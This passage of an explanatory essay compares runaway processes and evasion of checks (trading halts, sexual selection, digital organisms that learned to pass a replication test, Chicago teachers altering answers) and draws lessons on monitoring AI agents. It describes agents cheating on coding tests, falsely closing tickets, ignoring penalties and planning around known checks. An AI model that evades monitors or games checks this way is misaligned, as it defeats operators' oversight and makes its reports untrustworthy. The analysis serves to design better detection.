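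*Critical Market Crashes* gives another reason to doubt trading halts. In the crash of October 1987, some countries with strict halts, including France, Switzerland and Israel, had among the largest losses. The comparison covers few countries and does not separate the effect of the halts from other differences between the markets, but it suggests that a pause of minutes or hours does little to stop a decline that lasts for days. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) still call trading halts "ill-understood and understudied".

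One proposed remedy is to trigger the halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level, so that traders have no fixed price to race towards. So far, the support for this proposal comes from a model.

### Runaway sexual selection

Traders can at least see the limit. In evolution, nobody sets one, and growth stops only when its costs catch up with it.

R. A. Fisher described the process in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Suppose that healthier male birds have slightly longer tails, and that some females prefer them. The preference is useful at first because it leads to healthier chicks. Those chicks tend to inherit both the father's long tail and the mother's preference, so the two traits spread together. As more females prefer long tails, a long tail brings more mates even if it no longer indicates health, and a female who chooses a long-tailed male benefits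 because her sons will attract mates too. Fisher argued that tail length and the preference for it would then increase at an accelerating rate until the harm to survival balanced the advantage in mating.

An example with invented numbers shows where selection for longer tails stops. Suppose the first extra 10 cm of tail lowers a male's chance of surviving to breed by 5%, the next 10 cm by another 10%, the next by 15%, and so on. The table gives survival multiplied by the number of matings, with an ordinary male set to 1.

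| Extra tail | Survival | Offspring if each 10 cm brings 20% more matings | Offspring if each 10 cm brings 50% more matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 cm | 73% | 1.26 | 2.45 |
| 60 cm | 31% | 0.91 | 3.48 |
| 70 cm | 20% | 0.71 | 3.39 |

Tails stop growing at 30 cm extra with the weaker preference and at 60 cm extra with the stronger one. At 60 cm, fewer than a third of males survive to breed. Falling survival always stops the growth eventually, but a stronger preference does more harm to the species first.

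In a field experiment published in 1982, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds in Kenya. These males attracted more mates than males with ordinary tails, so female preference was not what limited tail length. The experiment doesn't prove that Fisher's process produced the birds' long tails, because females might prefer long tails as a sign of health.

### Digital organisms that evaded a test

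Evolution in a computer can be just as hard to limit, and its designers can see exactly what happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects cases from researchers in the field. One came from Charles Ofria, who was studying small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time.

Ofria wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rates rose again. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

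He replaced the fixed inputs with random ones like those in the main environment, but copying rates still rose. Programs could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and they now used the random inputs to vary whether they performed them. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it survived, it could copy faster afterwards.

Repeating the test would have reduced the benefit without removing it. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times, a mutant that sped up half the time would have passed all ten tests about once in 1,000 tries, but one that sped up only 5% of the time would have passed all ten about 60% of the time.

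The programs evolved to evade the test without foresight or awareness of being tested. The test removed every mutant it caught, so only those it couldn't catch remained. Training against a monitor can produce evasion in the same way, even in a model that never reasons about the monitor.

### Teachers who altered test answers

In the Chicago public schools, the people being scored could reason about the check, and researchers tested their detection method properly. From 1996, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and from 1997 it made some pupils repeat a year if they scored too low. Both decisions depended on a multiple-choice test, and school staff gave the test and handled the answer sheets afterwards.

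The economists Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for staff who had changed pupils' answers or supplied the right ones. They had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, which came to more than 700,000 pupil records. Their method combines two signs. The first is a large gain in scores that disappears the following year, when the pupils have a different teacher. For each class they ranked this year's gain and next year's against all other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

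(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks 0.98 this year and 0.05 next year scores 1.86 out of a possible 2. If it instead ranks 0.60 next year, as it might after a year with a very good teacher, it scores 1.12.

The second sign is an odd pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on past scores and background, and then measured four things:

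- the least likely block of identical answers on consecutive questions
- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test
- whether they matched unusually well on only a few questions
- whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right

An honest class can show either sign but rarely shows both. If the signs were unrelated, only 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% on both. The actual share was about 1.3%, and Jacob and Levitt estimated from the excess that staff had cheated in 1.1% of classes on any one test. Counting all four tests and trying other cutoffs, they estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes a year.

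They regard this as a minimum. When they altered real answer sheets to test the method, it detected only 4% of cases in which they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected just under 60%, or 34% if they spread the changes out instead of making them in a block. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who achieved a gain of the same size honestly.

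Cheating also varied with the incentives. After the reforms it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, where staff had the most to fear, but not in average or better ones. It was about 50% more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65% less common in mixed-age classes, where a cheater would have needed two sets of correct answers.

### The retest

In spring 2002 a school district invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). The following year's scores did not exist yet, so they had to choose using the current year's score gains and answer patterns. They also included two groups of classes that they did not suspect of cheating. Three to four weeks after the original test, specially trained district staff gave the 117 chosen classes a different version of it and kept the answer sheets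 under guard.

| Group | Classes | Reading gain over the year | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year, so the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress. The randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points on average, and those with large gains but ordinary answers lost nothing on average. The largest fall in that last group was 7 points, which more than 80% of the most suspicious classes exceeded. Without these two unsuspected groups, the drop would have been hard to interpret, because staff told the pupils that the retest didn't count, so they might have tried less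 hard, and exceptional scores tend to fall on a second test anyway.

The mathematics results were less clear-cut. The most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points, while the honest high achievers lost 3.3. Even after that loss, the suspicious classes had made above-average progress, probably because choosing classes by their gains had also included some with good teachers.

On the retest, classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than others. Identical blocks of answers predicted a loss of only about 3 points, although they look much more incriminating. The method would not have selected the four classes that were anonymously accused, and those classes kept most of their gains.

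The district investigated 29 classes. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported that the district fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case of discipline for such cheating in the preceding decade, although the district had been retesting about 100 classes a year.

### What carries over to AI systems

The retest carries over most directly. Suppose a company suspects that some of its coding agent's runs involved cheating, and it checks those programs with new tests the agent has never seen. The share that pass falls by 30 percentage points. If the share also falls by 5 points in randomly chosen runs, the new tests are probably harder, and cheating explains at most about 25 points of the drop in the suspected runs. The company should also retest high-scoring runs that look clean, to check whether its warning signs can distinguish cheating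 from good work.

The detection method carries over less well to AI systems because it ranks classes against one another. It worked in Chicago because most teachers were honest and those who cheated did so in their own ways. Copies of an AI model share the same policy, and if they all learn the same exploit, no run stands out from the rest. An operator therefore needs a baseline from outside the group, such as runs that staff checked before the exploit could have appeared.

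Many copies can also cause harm that none would cause alone. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this "accidental steering". In his simplest model, a metric matches the goal up to some limit and works against it beyond that. Each agent's influence is below the limit, but their combined influence is above it. Suppose a warehouse can send 100 replacement parts a day, and ten copies of a support agent each promise 15. Together they promise 150, so at least 50 customers wait longer each day. Testing a single copy would not reveal the problem, because the warehouse can easily send 15 parts a day.

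The speed of a feedback loop affects whether a person can intervene in time. The Amazon programs went through one cycle a day, so a biologist with a web browser had time to work out both rules. The 52 cycles would take less than an hour at one cycle a minute, and less than a minute at one a second. Manheim thinks the speed of such systems is almost certainly beyond feasible human control already. Only an automatic limit, like the five-second halt in 2010, can act in time on loops this fast.

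AI systems also lack many of the natural limits that restrain exploitation elsewhere. A long tail makes a bird easier to catch, and a teacher who alters 30 answer sheets has to spend time on it and may lose a job. Closing a ticket falsely takes the support agent less effort than solving it, and the agent has no job to lose. An operator can add a penalty, but that works only if the system responds to it. In BioBlue, GPT-4o mini kept raising its consumption despite ever larger penalties. Predation limits tail length even if no bird changes its behaviour, because the birds with the longest tails die more often. A spending limit that the agent can't change is closer to this than a penalty is, because it works however the agent responds.

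Finally, an optimiser can use information about how a check works to plan around it. Some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation procedure, and an owner of power plants or lines who knows it can schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour. Manheim gives the example of the energy company Enron, which did this legally. A capable language model can plan in a similar way if its instructions, its tools or its own tests of the system reveal how the check works.

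Even an honest agent might respond badly to a limit it can see. If ten copies share a refund budget of $2,000 a day and each can read the balance, a copy that expects the money to run out has a reason to approve refunds before examining them properly. This is the magnet effect in another setting, and nobody appears to have tested for it in AI agents. An operator could remove that incentive by hiding the balance or by reserving $200 a day for each copy.
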